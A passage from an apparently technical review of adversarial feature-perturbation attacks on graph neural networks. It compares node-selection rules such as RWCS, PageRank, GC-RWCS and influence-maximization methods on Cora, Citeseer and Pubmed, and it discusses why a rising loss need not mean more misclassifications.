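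In the main tests, five of 25 devices trained on corrupted images of clothing and passed on the resulting models. The table gives the final accuracy of the honest devices when all devices had the same mix of classes. Lower accuracy again means a stronger attack.

| Placement of the five adversaries | Geometric graphs | Preferential-attachment graphs |
|---|---|---|
| Highest eigenvector centrality | 34.3% | 19.3% |
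| Random | 21.4% | 21.1% |
| Spread out, then moved towards central neighbours | 19.9% | 20.4% |

Placement by eigenvector centrality was much worse than random placement on geometric graphs, where devices have random positions on a square and link to others nearby. It was slightly better than random placement on sparse preferential-attachment graphs, where new devices tend to link to those that already have many links, which produces hubs. It lost that advantage when Piaseczny and colleagues made these graphs denser. On graphs with purely random links, where most devices have similar scores, placement made little difference.

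The missing division may not be the main problem, even though honest devices average what they receive. On an undirected graph, repeated averaging gives each node a long-run influence proportional to its degree, so if the division were the main problem, placement by degree should have done well. Instead, it was also worse than random on the geometric graphs. This argument is approximate because the geometric graphs are directed.

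Overlap between the adversaries' neighbourhoods is a better explanation. Piaseczny and colleagues note that central nodes may cluster together and so mostly influence the same neighbours. This is especially likely in a geometric graph, where the best-connected devices are close together in the most crowded part of the square. Five adversaries there attack the same few devices, while distant devices train with little interference.

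The theoretical argument against eigenvector centrality is inconclusive. It rests on a lower bound on the damage, which choosing the most central devices need not maximize. The proof assumes an undirected graph in which every device has the same degree. If such a graph is connected, all its devices have the same eigenvector centrality, so none is more central than another.

The experiments that varied the number of adversaries are more informative. On geometric graphs with ten devices and one adversary, placement by eigenvector centrality did the most damage, 13.1% more over the whole training run than the spread-out placement. A single adversary has no other to overlap with. On preferential-attachment graphs too, eigenvector centrality led in small networks and fell behind as the number of adversaries grew.

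## Why a higher loss need not mean more errors

The column sum comes from an analysis of the loss, but the attacker wants to cause errors. In 2020, Ma and colleagues found that attacking the nodes with the highest column sums raised the loss a great deal but caused relatively few errors. Choosing nodes by PageRank had almost the same effect. In more than half of the settings they tested, choosing the same number of nodes at random caused more errors than using either score.

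### The 2020 experiments

Ma and colleagues attacked two-layer GCNs and two versions of a seven-layer JK-Net on Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed. For each node, JKNetConcat joins the outputs of all layers end to end, while JKNetMaxpool keeps the largest value in each position across layers. The researchers split each graph at random 40 times, with 60% of the nodes for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing, and reported the average accuracy on the test nodes.

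Every attack perturbed 1% of the nodes in the same way, so differences in accuracy come from the choice of nodes. The main results cover the 10% and 30% degree caps, and an appendix adds the 20% cap.

Ma and colleagues increased the perturbation strength λ on Citeseer with the GCN and tracked cross-entropy and accuracy. When they chose nodes by column sum, the loss rose almost linearly. PageRank's results were so close to these that a NeurIPS reviewer thought they were missing from the plot. Choosing nodes by either score raised the loss much more than choosing them by degree or betweenness.

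For both walk-based scores, accuracy soon levelled off while the loss kept climbing. The corrected score GC-RWCS, explained in the next section, raised the loss the least of all the rules but lowered accuracy the most at larger λ.

The curves levelled off in a similar way when Ma and colleagues increased the number of altered features instead of λ. Both tests kept the number of perturbed nodes fixed, so they show that perturbing the same nodes more strongly adds few errors. Ma and colleagues instead describe the pattern as a diminishing return from adding more nodes to the attack, which neither test measured. One of the NeurIPS reviewers suggested that the number of perturbed nodes would be a better measure of the attack's strength.

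A later comparison suggests that the levelling off persists well beyond λ = 1. In 2021 Ma and colleagues reran the original set-up and also tested a version with λ = 10. On Citeseer, with the GCN and the 10% cap, accuracy under RWCS was 69.9% in the original set-up and 69.5% with λ = 10. Accuracy fell more when targets were chosen by degree, from 68.2% to 63.9%, or by betweenness, from 70.0% to 65.6%. The comparison is rough because the λ = 10 version also took its perturbation from separately trained models.

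### Accuracy under each score

The table gives the percentage accuracy of the GCN and JKNetConcat. Lower accuracy means a stronger attack. The results for JKNetMaxpool are within about two percentage points of those for JKNetConcat.

| Cap | Graph and model | No attack | Random | PageRank | RWCS | Degree | Betweenness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Cora, GCN | 85.6 | 81.3 | 79.4 | 79.5 | 78.2 | 79.7 |
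| 10% | Cora, JKNetConcat | 86.2 | 68.8 | 71.6 | 71.2 | 60.7 | 60.5 |
| 10% | Citeseer, GCN | 75.1 | 71.3 | 70.1 | 69.9 | 67.5 | 68.9 |
| 10% | Citeseer, JKNetConcat | 72.9 | 60.8 | 61.5 | 60.8 | 52.5 | 53.5 |
| 10% | Pubmed, GCN | 85.7 | 82.0 | 80.3 | 79.8 | 78.9 | 78.5 |
| 10% | Pubmed, JKNetConcat | 85.8 | 75.9 | 71.3 | 70.7 | 63.4 | 67.1 |
| 30% | Cora, GCN | 85.6 | 82.6 | 82.6 | 82.8 | 80.7 | 81.8 |
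| 30% | Cora, JKNetConcat | 86.2 | 70.7 | 79.6 | 79.3 | 64.9 | 64.1 |
| 30% | Citeseer, GCN | 75.1 | 72.6 | 72.9 | 72.9 | 70.4 | 70.7 |
| 30% | Citeseer, JKNetConcat | 72.9 | 62.7 | 70.2 | 69.8 | 56.9 | 56.3 |
| 30% | Pubmed, GCN | 85.7 | 82.6 | 83.0 | 82.1 | 81.5 | 81.3 |
| 30% | Pubmed, JKNetConcat | 85.8 | 77.3 | 79.3 | 77.8 | 72.4 | 74.1 |

On Cora with JKNetConcat at the 30% cap, attacking random nodes lowered accuracy by 15.5 points, more than twice the drop from attacking nodes chosen by RWCS (6.9 points) or PageRank (6.6 points). The standard errors are 1.1 points for random selection and about half a point for the two scores, so chance cannot explain the gap.

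At the 10% cap, both scores did better than random choice on Pubmed with every model and against the GCN on all three graphs, but worse on Cora with JKNetConcat. RWCS did worse than random in 11 of the 18 combinations of graph, model and cap, and PageRank in 12. Some of the differences from random are too small to mean much, especially for the GCN, but those on Cora and Citeseer with the JK-Nets at the 30% cap range from six to nine points.

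Tightening the cap weakens RWCS much more than it weakens random choice. In the appendix, JKNetConcat's accuracy on Cora under RWCS rises from 71.7% at the 10% cap to 76.8% at 20% and 79.7% at 30%, while its accuracy under random choice is 68.8%, 71.7% and 70.7%. The appendix values for RWCS differ from those in the main table by up to 1.6 points, but the overall pattern is the same.

Degree lowered accuracy more than either walk-based score in all 18 combinations, and betweenness did so in 17. Yet in the Citeseer test, degree and betweenness raised the loss less than the walk-based scores did.

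The 2021 experiments by Ma and colleagues gave the same worse-than-random result with a perturbation built without using the model under attack. On Cora with JKNetMaxpool at the 30% cap, accuracy after the attack was 73.0% when targets were chosen at random, 77.2% with PageRank and 77.1% with RWCS. The result therefore does not depend on the information leak in the 2020 set-up.

### RWCS against PageRank

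In the main 2020 results, RWCS and PageRank were never more than 1.5 points apart. At the 20% cap the differences were somewhat larger, but neither score was consistently better. PageRank did more damage on Cora with JKNetConcat (74.5% against 76.8%), and RWCS did more on Pubmed with the same model (76.0% against 77.7%). These results give little reason to prefer one score to the other.

Yang and colleagues found a much larger gap when they reran the older methods as baselines for their own attack. They used two-layer versions of all models, the 10% cap and 20 trials. On Pubmed with JKNetMaxpool, accuracy was 70.5% under PageRank, 79.1% under random choice and 82.3% under RWCS, so the attack was clearly stronger with PageRank than with random choice, and weaker with RWCS. On Cora with the same model, all three accuracies were between 79.1% and 79.9%.

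The Pubmed result is hard to reconcile with the similarity of the two scores. In the same rerun, GC-RWCS also did worse than random choice on Pubmed, whereas Ma and colleagues had found it to be the strongest rule there. This suggests that the implementations differed. Counting the nodes that both scores select would help settle this, but neither group reports that count.

### An explanation based on thresholds

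A node's loss keeps growing after its prediction becomes wrong, so perturbing a set of nodes can raise the total loss a lot by strongly affecting only a few nodes.

The example graph of two stars and a tree shows how a higher loss can occur without more errors. Suppose a two-layer model classifies every node correctly before the attack, and the attacker perturbs two nodes. The two star centres have a total influence of 3.68, slightly more than the 3.56 for the tree's root h and one star centre. Choosing targets by column sum therefore selects the two centres.

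We now give every node the same threshold, meaning the total influence that the perturbed nodes must have on it before its prediction becomes wrong. At a threshold of 0.05, the two centres cause 10 errors, because the stars contain only 10 nodes. The other pair causes 22, because h has an influence of at least 0.08 on all 17 nodes of the tree. At a threshold of 0.3, h's influence is too small to flip any node's prediction, even its own, so that pair causes only 5 errors, while the two centres still cause 10.

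A stronger perturbation lowers the threshold because each unit of influence then shifts the logits further. In the table below, the correct class leads by 0.3 at every node before the attack, and the attack reduces this lead by the perturbation strength times the influence the node receives. The table uses the Carlini–Wagner loss.

| Strength | Threshold | Errors, two centres | Loss, two centres | Errors, h and a centre | Loss, h and a centre |
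|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 10 | 0.68 | 5 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 10 | 4.36 | 6 | 2.28 |
| 4 | 0.075 | 10 | 11.72 | 22 | 7.64 |
| 6 | 0.05 | 10 | 19.08 | 22 | 14.76 |

Attacking the two centres produces the higher loss at every strength, and that loss rises by 3.68 per unit of strength, but the number of errors stays at 10. The Citeseer test showed the same pattern, with loss rising almost linearly while accuracy levelled off.

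The two centres cause more errors only while the perturbation is weak. Experiments by Ma and colleagues in 2021 offer some support for this. When they varied λ between 0 and 1, the plain column sum sometimes beat InfMax-Unif, one of their set-based methods, at very small λ, for example on the GCN.

Overlap between perturbed nodes has a similar effect. At a threshold of 0.05, perturbing h alone flips the whole tree. Adding one of its children to the attack raises the total influence by 1.63 and also raises the loss, but causes no new errors. Adding a star centre instead causes five new errors.

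### How random choice can win

The same reasoning can produce a worse-than-random result. Suppose the perturbation is so strong that any influence at all flips a node. The number of errors then equals the number of nodes within reach of the two perturbed nodes. The table shows this number for several selection rules. For rules that involve chance, it is the average over all possible pairs.

| Rule | Errors, two layers | Errors, four layers |
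|---|---|---|
| Column sum or PageRank (two star centres) | 10 | 10 |
| Random choice | 10.4 | 18.2 |
| Highest degree, with ties broken at random | 13.9 | 19.0 |
| Betweenness (h and one of its children) | 17 | 17 |

Random choice is about as good as the column sum with two layers and much better with four. With four layers, a perturbation anywhere in the tree reaches all 17 of its nodes, while the star centres still reach only their own leaves. Extra layers help an attacker only if they let the perturbed nodes reach more of the graph.

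The benchmark results at the 30% cap show a similar contrast between shallow and deep models. On Cora, random choice and RWCS lowered the two-layer GCN's accuracy by 3.0 and 2.8 points, but they lowered the seven-layer JKNetConcat's by 15.5 and 6.9. On Citeseer, the drops were 2.5 and 2.2 points for the GCN and 10.2 and 3.1 for JKNetConcat. Pubmed fits this pattern less well, since the two rules lowered JKNetConcat's accuracy by similar amounts (8.5 and 8.0 points). A GCN and a JK-Net also differ in more than depth, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the extra layers.

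Small separate components, whose centres can have high column sums, may account for part of the difference between the graphs. Cora and Citeseer have many such components, while Pubmed is a single component. Pubmed is also the graph where the walk-based scores beat random choice against every model at the 10% cap. But separate components cannot be the full explanation, because PageRank did worse than random choice on Pubmed too at the 30% cap.

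A tight cap could have the same effect inside a large component, because the centres of small clusters then tend to have the highest column sums. These centres strongly influence their neighbours but may have little effect on more distant nodes.

### Evidence from attacks on edges

The Citeseer test measured the cross-entropy, which behaves like the Carlini–Wagner loss once a node is badly misclassified. Suppose there are two classes, and the logit of the correct class exceeds the other by x. As x falls, the cross-entropy rises at a rate of 1/(1 + e^x). This rate is 0.05 for a correctly classified node with x = 3 and 0.95 for a misclassified node with x = −3. Lowering x slightly therefore raises the loss 20 times as much for the misclassified node, even though it cannot produce another error.

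*Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale* (Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues, 2021) studied a different kind of attack, in which the attacker knows the whole model and adds or deletes edges to cause as many errors as possible. On large graphs, the cross-entropy often rose without accuracy falling. The paper plotted the classification margins of the attacked nodes on Pubmed, using a one-layer GCN and a budget of 1% of the edges. An attack that maximized the cross-entropy wasted much of this budget on nodes that the model already misclassified.

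Geisler and colleagues addressed this with a loss that levels off. They applied the hyperbolic tangent, an S-shaped function with values between −1 and 1, to the difference between the highest logit among the wrong classes and the logit of the correct class. Changes to nodes near the decision boundary then affect the loss most, and pushing a badly misclassified node further adds almost nothing. They report that their alternatives to the usual losses can double the strength of an attack.

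Ignoring misclassified nodes was less reliable. A version of the cross-entropy that counts only correctly classified nodes made one attack algorithm more than 200% stronger but hardly improved another. Geisler and colleagues suggest that nodes moved back and forth across the decision boundary in the second algorithm because the attack stopped pushing them as soon as they were misclassified.

They also criticize a version of the Carlini–Wagner loss that ignores misclassified nodes. This version gives a node far from the boundary as much weight as one close to it, so in the worst case an attack uses its whole budget on confident predictions and changes none of them. The version Ma and colleagues use to derive the column sum is different, because it is zero for correctly classified nodes.

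In *Towards Reasonable Budget Allocation in Untargeted Graph Structure Attacks via Gradient Debias*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2023) describe the same waste in poisoning attacks that change edges before training. They attribute this to the derivative of the cross-entropy with respect to p, the probability that the model gives to the right class. The derivative has size 1/p, so a node with p = 0.1 gets four times the weight of a node with p = 0.4.

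They illustrate this with two classes and one deleted edge. The deletion lowers the probability of the correct class, p, from 0.7 to 0.2 at one node and leaves it at 0.6 at another. The first node is now misclassified, so the attacker should turn to the second. But the gradient gives the first node a weight of 5 and the second a weight of 1.7, so an attack that follows it will probably continue with the first. Liu and colleagues remove this bias by using p itself as the attacker's objective, which gives every node equal weight.

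Both papers support the point that the loss can rise without new errors, but they are only indirect evidence about RWCS. Their attacks follow the gradient of the loss and tend to focus on nodes that are already misclassified, while RWCS doesn't use predictions. If RWCS wastes influence on such nodes, the reason is where its high-scoring nodes lie in the graph.

### Are thresholds equal?

The example assumes one threshold for all nodes, but real nodes differ in how easily their predicted labels flip. Ngo and colleagues report that under the three strongest attacks in their benchmark, the misclassification rate on Cora was nearly 0.9 for nodes of degree 1 and negligible for nodes of degree 14 or 15. On Citeseer, it fell from 0.84 at degree 1 to almost zero at degree 14.

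The variation in the benchmark's rates with degree may reflect differences in influence more than differences in thresholds. Changing one edge alters a larger share of a poorly connected node's neighbourhood. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (2023) allowed for this in its attacks on single nodes by setting the budget in proportion to the target's degree, and the attacks flipped the same fraction of targets with five neighbours as of targets with one. Its attacks on the whole graph did not clearly favour poorly connected nodes either. The column sum already divides by degree, so the thresholds, which are expressed in terms of influence, may vary less with degree than the benchmark's rates do.

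Thresholds would still vary with the classification margin. *Simple and Efficient Partial Graph Adversarial Attack* (2023) compared several node properties with robustness and found that degree and margin were the most closely related to it, ahead of PageRank, eigenvector centrality and the clustering coefficient. An attacker can read the degree from the graph but needs the model's outputs to compute the margin.

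### Testing the explanation

The threshold account fits the results, but nobody appears to have tested it directly for PageRank or RWCS. Ma and colleagues published loss curves only for Citeseer with the GCN, while the large worse-than-random results are for the JK-Nets. On the JK-Nets, the highest-scoring nodes may not even raise the loss. The problem would then lie in the estimate of influence, which comes from a theory of GCNs, rather than in the difference between loss and errors.

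Another possible explanation is the direction of the perturbation. If the high-scoring nodes happen to lie among documents of the class that the perturbation favours, altering them does little harm. There would then be fewer errors even if no node received more influence than was needed to misclassify it.

The closest thing to a published analysis of the selected nodes is a set of drawings in the 2021 paper by Ma and colleagues. They marked the nodes that each strategy picked on a small artificial graph with four communities. The strategies that did better on the benchmarks spread their choices more evenly over the communities. This agrees with the idea that overlap wastes influence, but the comparison is visual, covers only one graph, and doesn't count the affected nodes.

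Recording every node's margin before and after the attack, as Geisler and colleagues did for edges, would test this explanation directly. If it is right, most of the extra loss under RWCS should come from nodes that were already misclassified or that a much weaker perturbation would have flipped. Grouping the nodes by true class would show whether the favoured class plays a part.

Another test would compare sets of nodes with equal total column sums, one concentrated and one spread out, like the two pairs in the example. The concentrated set should cause more errors when λ is small and fewer when λ is large. Repeating the comparison with 0.5%, 1% and 2% of the nodes would also provide the missing evidence on diminishing returns from adding nodes.

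## Selecting nodes as a set: greedy correction and influence maximization

Ranking nodes by column sum gives each node a fixed score, so when two perturbed nodes influence the same neighbours, that influence is counted twice. Set-based methods score each candidate by how much it adds to the effect of the nodes already chosen. Ma and colleagues introduced one such method, the greedily corrected RWCS (GC-RWCS), in 2020, after finding that perturbing nodes with high column sums raised the loss without causing many more errors. In 2021 they derived two more set-based methods from the number of errors rather than the loss.

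### Diminishing returns and the greedy guarantee

A function f of a set of nodes has diminishing returns, or is submodular, if a node never adds more to a larger set than to a smaller one inside it. For any sets S ⊆ T and any node i outside T:

f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ≥ f(T ∪ {i}) − f(T)

Coverage has this property. In a two-layer model on the example graph, perturbing a child n of the root covers eight nodes on its own, but it adds none if h has already been perturbed, because h reaches the whole tree.

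Greedy selection picks the node that adds the most, then the node that adds the most to that one, and so on. For a submodular function that starts at zero and never falls as the set grows, this achieves at least 63% of the best possible value. To see why, let V be the value of the best set of r nodes. Adding that whole set to the current selection would close the gap to V, so by diminishing returns the separate gains of its members must sum to at least the gap. At least one member therefore closes at least 1/r of the gap, and the greedy choice does at least as well. After r picks, the remaining gap is at most (1 − 1/r)^r × V, which is less than 37% of V. The guarantee still holds under a degree cap, which only shortens the list of candidates.

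The number of errors, however, need not be submodular. Suppose every node in the tree has a threshold of 0.15, and let x be one of the leaves. Perturbing h or x alone flips only the perturbed node. Perturbing both flips five nodes, because x's parent and its two neighbouring leaves now receive at least 0.20. Adding x therefore causes four more errors if h is already perturbed, but only one if no node is. Greedy selection has no guarantee when returns can increase like this.

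### How GC-RWCS chooses nodes

GC-RWCS replaces influence with a yes-or-no judgement about which nodes a candidate affects:

1. In each row of M^L, change the l largest nonzero entries to 1 and all other entries to 0.
2. Choose the candidate with the most ones in its column.
3. Clear every row where the chosen column has a 1, on the assumption that the attack has already flipped those nodes.
4. Drop the chosen node and everything within k edges of it from the list of candidates.
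5. Repeat from step 2 until the set has r nodes.

Ma and colleagues used L = 4, l = 30 and k = 1 in all their main experiments. The table shows the example graph's column counts for L = 2. No row has more than 17 nonzero entries, so l = 30 keeps them all.

| Node | Count at the start | Count after choosing h |
|---|---|---|
| Root h | 17 | chosen |
| Child n | 8 | 0 |
| Leaf of the tree | 5 | 0 |
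| Star centre c | 5 | 5 |
| Leaf of a star | 5 | 5 |

The method chooses h first and then a node in one of the stars, whereas the plain column sum would choose the two star centres. The method's second choice is a tie because a star's centre and its leaves all reach the same five nodes, even though the centre has an influence of 0.35 on each leaf and one leaf has only 0.10 on another. With L = 4, all 17 nodes of the tree also tie for first place.

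The cutoff l selects influences by rank, not by strength. In a row with fewer than 30 nonzero entries, even a tiny influence counts. In a row with more, only the 30 strongest influences count, including any from hubs that the degree cap excludes from selection. One reason to keep the walk short is that, as L grows, every row within a large component approaches the same degree-based distribution. The best-connected nodes would eventually fill all 30 places, leaving none for the permitted candidates.

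### Testing the submodularity argument

In 2020 Ma and colleagues argued that the misclassification rate is approximately submodular, which would justify a greedy method. They considered the smallest sets of perturbed nodes that can flip each node's prediction. If perturbing one suitable node is always enough, the rate measures coverage and is exactly submodular. Their Proposition 2 allows a small number of exceptions and relies on three assumptions about which sets cause errors.

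Perturbing more nodes can correct an error, although the assumption that it never does looks the least controversial. In the earlier example, a perturbation towards class A eventually gave a misclassified class A node the right prediction.

Another assumption, labelled "homophily", is that any set of two or more nodes that causes a misclassification has at least one misclassified node. This is true by definition, so the proof does not rely on linked nodes being similar. It therefore gives no formal support to the rule of excluding neighbours, which homophily was supposed to motivate.

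The result depends mainly on the assumption of a "considerable perturbation". This requires that, for every set S the attacker might perturb, more than r/(r + 1) of the nodes the model then gets wrong could each be made wrong by perturbing just one member of S. That share is over 96% with Cora's budget of 27 nodes and over 99% with Pubmed's budget of 197. In the example with h and x, it is two out of five. A very strong perturbation would satisfy the condition, since any influence at all would then flip a node's prediction, but the paper doesn't measure the share for the perturbations it used.

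Nodes that the model misclassified before the attack automatically meet the condition and count towards this share, which makes the condition easier to meet but the conclusion weaker. On Cora, the two-layer GCN misclassified 14.4% of test nodes without an attack and 21.5% after the GC-RWCS attack at the 10% cap. If 21.5% were the best possible result, a guarantee of 63% of it would be 13.6%, which is lower than the misclassification rate without an attack.

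GC-RWCS maximizes a count of ones in a matrix rather than the true number of errors, which the attacker cannot evaluate. This count is exactly submodular, so the greedy guarantee holds for it when k = 0. When k = 1, the proof fails because the best remaining node may be one that the method has excluded.

### Results and ablations for GC-RWCS

The method did well in the 2020 experiments, whatever the status of the theory. The table compares it with the plain column sum and the other baseline that lowered accuracy most, which was always either degree or betweenness.

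| Cap | Graph and model | RWCS | Best other baseline | GC-RWCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Cora, GCN | 79.5 | 78.2 | 78.5 |
| 10% | Cora, JKNetConcat | 71.2 | 60.5 | 52.7 |
| 10% | Citeseer, GCN | 69.9 | 67.5 | 65.1 |
| 10% | Citeseer, JKNetConcat | 60.8 | 52.5 | 46.6 |
| 10% | Pubmed, GCN | 79.8 | 78.5 | 77.3 |
| 10% | Pubmed, JKNetConcat | 70.7 | 63.4 | 62.1 |
| 30% | Cora, GCN | 82.8 | 80.7 | 80.7 |
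| 30% | Cora, JKNetConcat | 79.3 | 64.1 | 59.1 |
| 30% | Citeseer, GCN | 72.9 | 70.4 | 67.8 |
| 30% | Citeseer, JKNetConcat | 69.8 | 56.3 | 49.0 |
| 30% | Pubmed, GCN | 82.1 | 81.3 | 80.3 |
| 30% | Pubmed, JKNetConcat | 77.8 | 72.4 | 69.2 |

Including JKNetMaxpool, GC-RWCS lowered accuracy the most in 16 of 18 settings. In the other two, both with the GCN on Cora, it tied with degree once and came second to it once. The correction helped most where the plain column sum had done worse than random choice. On Cora with JKNetConcat at the 30% cap, accuracy fell by 27.1 points with the correction, compared with 6.9 without it.

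A test of k on Cora at the 30% cap, reported in the reply to the NeurIPS reviewers, partly shows how much of this comes from clearing rows and how much from excluding neighbours.

| Selection rule | GCN | JKNetConcat |
|---|---|---|
| RWCS | 82.8 | 79.3 |
| GC-RWCS, k = 0 (no neighbours excluded) | 81.0 | 65.2 |
| GC-RWCS, k = 1 | 80.7 | 59.1 |
| GC-RWCS, k = 2 | 80.7 | 62.1 |

For JKNetConcat, GC-RWCS achieves most of its improvement over RWCS with k = 0. Excluding immediate neighbours lowers accuracy by another six points. The three-point difference between k = 1 and k = 2 is within the noise, since the standard errors are 1.6 and 1.3. But with k = 0, GC-RWCS does not beat the simple scores. Degree gives 80.7 for the GCN, and betweenness gives 64.1 for JKNetConcat, so the reply's claim that k = 0 still beats all the other baselines is wrong for both models.

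The choice of L matters less. The table gives accuracy under GC-RWCS for four settings.

| Setting | L = 3 | L = 4 | L = 5 | L = 6 | L = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, GCN, 10% cap | 78.6 | 78.5 | 78.9 | 78.5 | 78.1 |
| Cora, JKNetConcat, 30% cap | 57.3 | 59.1 | 59.8 | 59.8 | 60.2 |
| Citeseer, GCN, 10% cap | 64.8 | 65.1 | 65.3 | 65.5 | 66.1 |
| Pubmed, JKNetConcat, 10% cap | 62.3 | 62.1 | 64.2 | 63.7 | 64.9 |

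Across all the settings Ma and colleagues tested, the largest spread is 2.9 points. The attack usually gets slightly weaker as L grows, even against the seven-layer JK-Nets, for which L = 7 would be the theoretical choice. This would fit with hubs taking up more of the 30 places on longer walks, but l stayed at 30 throughout and nobody has checked which nodes filled those places. On Pubmed with JKNetConcat, the attack weakens enough that degree, at 63.4%, outperforms GC-RWCS at L = 7.

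Ma and colleagues also ran a small test without any information from the model under attack. They generated two graphs of 3,000 nodes with ten features each, and computed the labels from known feature weights so that the attacker could know which features mattered. GC-RWCS lowered the GCN's accuracy most in four of six settings, and degree in the other two. This confirms that the attack can work without information from the model, but the margins were between 0.1 and 1.5 points, so the test gives little evidence of how much better GC-RWCS is.

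### An error condition for each node

In a 2021 preprint, published at the WSDM conference in 2022, Ma and colleagues started from the number of errors rather than the loss. They used the expression given earlier for the expected logits after an attack, H_j + R_j × s, where R_j is the total influence on node j and s holds each class's shift per unit of influence. If y is the right class, the prediction becomes wrong when some other class k overtakes it:

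H_jk + R_j s_k > H_jy + R_j s_y

If the perturbation favours k over y, so that s_k > s_y, this is equivalent to

R_j > (H_jy − H_jk) / (s_k − s_y)

The numerator is the lead of the right class over k before the attack, and the denominator is how much of that lead each unit of influence removes. For a node that starts out correctly classified, the threshold θ_j is the smallest such ratio over all classes k that the perturbation favours over y. The error condition is then

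sum over i in S of [M^L]_ji > θ_j

Suppose the correct class leads by 2 at node j, and each unit of influence reduces this lead by 40. The threshold θ_j is then 2/40 = 0.05, so a single perturbed node with an influence of 0.10 is enough to flip node j. If the perturbation does not raise any other class's score relative to the correct one's, θ_j is infinite and the attack cannot flip the node.

Ma and colleagues define θ_j using the class that wins after the attack. That class can depend on S, so their threshold is not strictly a fixed property of the node. Taking the smallest ratio fixes this for correctly classified nodes. For nodes that are already misclassified, a condition of the form "more influence than θ_j" may not work, because more influence sometimes corrects the error.

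The formula separates the influences, which the attacker can compute, from the thresholds, which the attacker cannot see. It also turns the attack into a version of influence maximization, a problem from social network research in which the aim is to choose a few people to adopt a product so that as many others as possible follow. In the linear threshold model, a person adopts once the combined influence of neighbours who have adopted is large enough. The attack is simpler in that it has only one round. A node that becomes misclassified does not go on to influence others, since M^L already includes all the steps through the graph.

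Ma and colleagues prove that this one-round form of influence maximization is NP-hard even when the thresholds are known, so no known algorithm solves every large instance in a reasonable time. They reduce from set cover, the problem of deciding whether some r sets in a given collection together contain every element. Each set becomes a candidate node, and each element becomes a node to affect. A candidate has the same influence α on every element of its set, and each element has the threshold α/2, so choosing any one set that contains an element is enough to affect it.

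The influences in that construction are arbitrary, whereas the attacker's come from random walks on a graph. But the attacker's problem still includes an NP-complete problem, dominating set, as a special case. When L = 1 and the thresholds are smaller than every nonzero influence, r nodes can affect the entire graph exactly when every node is either one of the r or adjacent to one of them.

### Treating the thresholds as random

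The attacker doesn't know the thresholds, so Ma and colleagues treat them as random. If F_j(x) is the probability that θ_j is below x, the expected number of errors is

sum over all nodes j of F_j(R_j)

The thresholds need not be independent, because the expectation of a sum is always the sum of the expectations. The expected number of errors is submodular if every F_j is concave for positive x, meaning that each additional unit of influence raises the probability of an error by no more than the previous unit did. This is equivalent to the probability density of θ_j never increasing for positive x.

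To check this, Ma and colleagues trained 1,000 GCNs on Cora from different starting weights and plotted the distribution of θ_j for 18 randomly selected nodes. Many of the plots look like bell curves, and they report that most of the density is above zero.

This is hard to reconcile with the model's accuracy. A negative threshold means that the node is misclassified without any attack. A symmetric bell curve decreases at every point above zero only if its centre is at or below zero, which would mean the node is misclassified at least half the time. The GCN classifies about 85% of Cora's test nodes correctly, so the typical curve should be centred above zero and rise between zero and its centre before it falls.

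The effect can be large. An example is a normal distribution of thresholds with standard deviation 0.01 and a mean that makes 14.5% of them negative, which matches the GCN's error rate before the attack. The first 0.005 of influence then raises the probability of an error by 14 percentage points, and the next 0.005 raises it by 19. Marginal returns increase until the influence reaches about 0.011.

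Even where the condition holds, the attacker faces one trained model rather than an average over many. If thresholds were independent, the number of errors in a large graph would be close to its expected value. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that independence is unrealistic, since the predictions of neighbouring nodes tend to be correlated.

### InfMax-Unif and its relation to RWCS

The simplest choice is to assume that each threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between −b and a. The value of b doesn't affect which nodes to choose, and maximizing the expected number of errors amounts to maximizing

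sum over all nodes j of min(R_j, a)

Each node's influence counts up to a, and any excess adds nothing. Ma and colleagues call greedy selection with this objective InfMax-Unif. InfMax-Norm instead assumes a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, so additional influence gradually counts for less rather than being cut off at a fixed point. A mean of zero implies that the model misclassifies half the nodes before the attack, which is far from true, but the attacker uses the curve only to rank candidates.

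The constant a connects the earlier methods. If a is at least 1, the objective is the sum of the column sums and InfMax-Unif is identical to RWCS, because each row of M^L sums to 1 and R_j therefore never exceeds 1. If a is smaller than every nonzero influence, each affected node contributes exactly a and the objective is a times the coverage. GC-RWCS without the exclusion of neighbours is InfMax-Unif with a = 1, applied to the matrix of zeros and ones.

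The table gives the objective for two pairs of nodes in the example graph, with L = 2.

| a | Two star centres | h and one star centre |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.50 | 1.10 |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 2.12 |
| 0.3 | 3.00 | 3.22 |
| 1 | 3.68 | 3.56 |

The preferred pair changes from the second to the first at a = 0.344. At a = 0.3, the pair containing h is still slightly ahead, although it did much worse earlier, when every node's threshold was exactly 0.3. Under the uniform assumption, many nodes have lower thresholds, which h's weak but widespread influence can exceed.

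InfMax-Unif can also partly discount overlap. With a = 0.3, the child n adds 1.40 if selected alone and 1.02 if selected after h, because n's leaves have received only 0.10 from h and more would still count. GC-RWCS, by contrast, reduces n's count from 8 to 0.

This explains why RWCS sometimes beat InfMax-Unif when the perturbation was very weak. Ma and colleagues fixed a at 0.01, but thresholds are inversely proportional to the perturbation strength λ. If 0.01 is right for λ = 10, the right value for λ = 0.1 is 1, and InfMax-Unif with a = 1 is the same as RWCS. They also tested values of a and σ between 0.005 and 0.02 at λ = 10 and found fairly stable results, especially for InfMax-Norm. That range covers only a factor of four, while the thresholds change by a factor of 100 between λ = 0.1 and λ = 10.

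### Results for the influence-maximization methods

The main tests used λ = 10 and the perturbation built from 20 separately trained GCNs. Ma and colleagues kept only features where at least 80% of these GCNs agreed on the direction that raises the loss, then took the 2% with the strongest average effect. The table shows accuracy after the attack for two of the three models.

| Cap | Graph and model | Random | RWCS | GC-RWCS | InfMax-Unif | InfMax-Norm |
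|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Cora, GCN | 77.6 | 75.7 | 70.0 | 68.8 | 69.1 |
| 10% | Cora, JKNetMaxpool | 70.5 | 75.0 | 57.6 | 56.5 | 56.9 |
| 10% | Citeseer, GCN | 69.7 | 69.5 | 60.5 | 60.7 | 60.5 |
| 10% | Citeseer, JKNetMaxpool | 59.0 | 61.4 | 45.0 | 44.4 | 45.0 |
| 10% | Pubmed, GCN | 79.1 | 78.1 | 70.4 | 69.5 | 67.5 |
| 10% | Pubmed, JKNetMaxpool | 74.7 | 73.0 | 56.7 | 55.6 | 54.0 |
| 30% | Cora, GCN | 78.9 | 80.6 | 72.1 | 71.7 | 72.1 |
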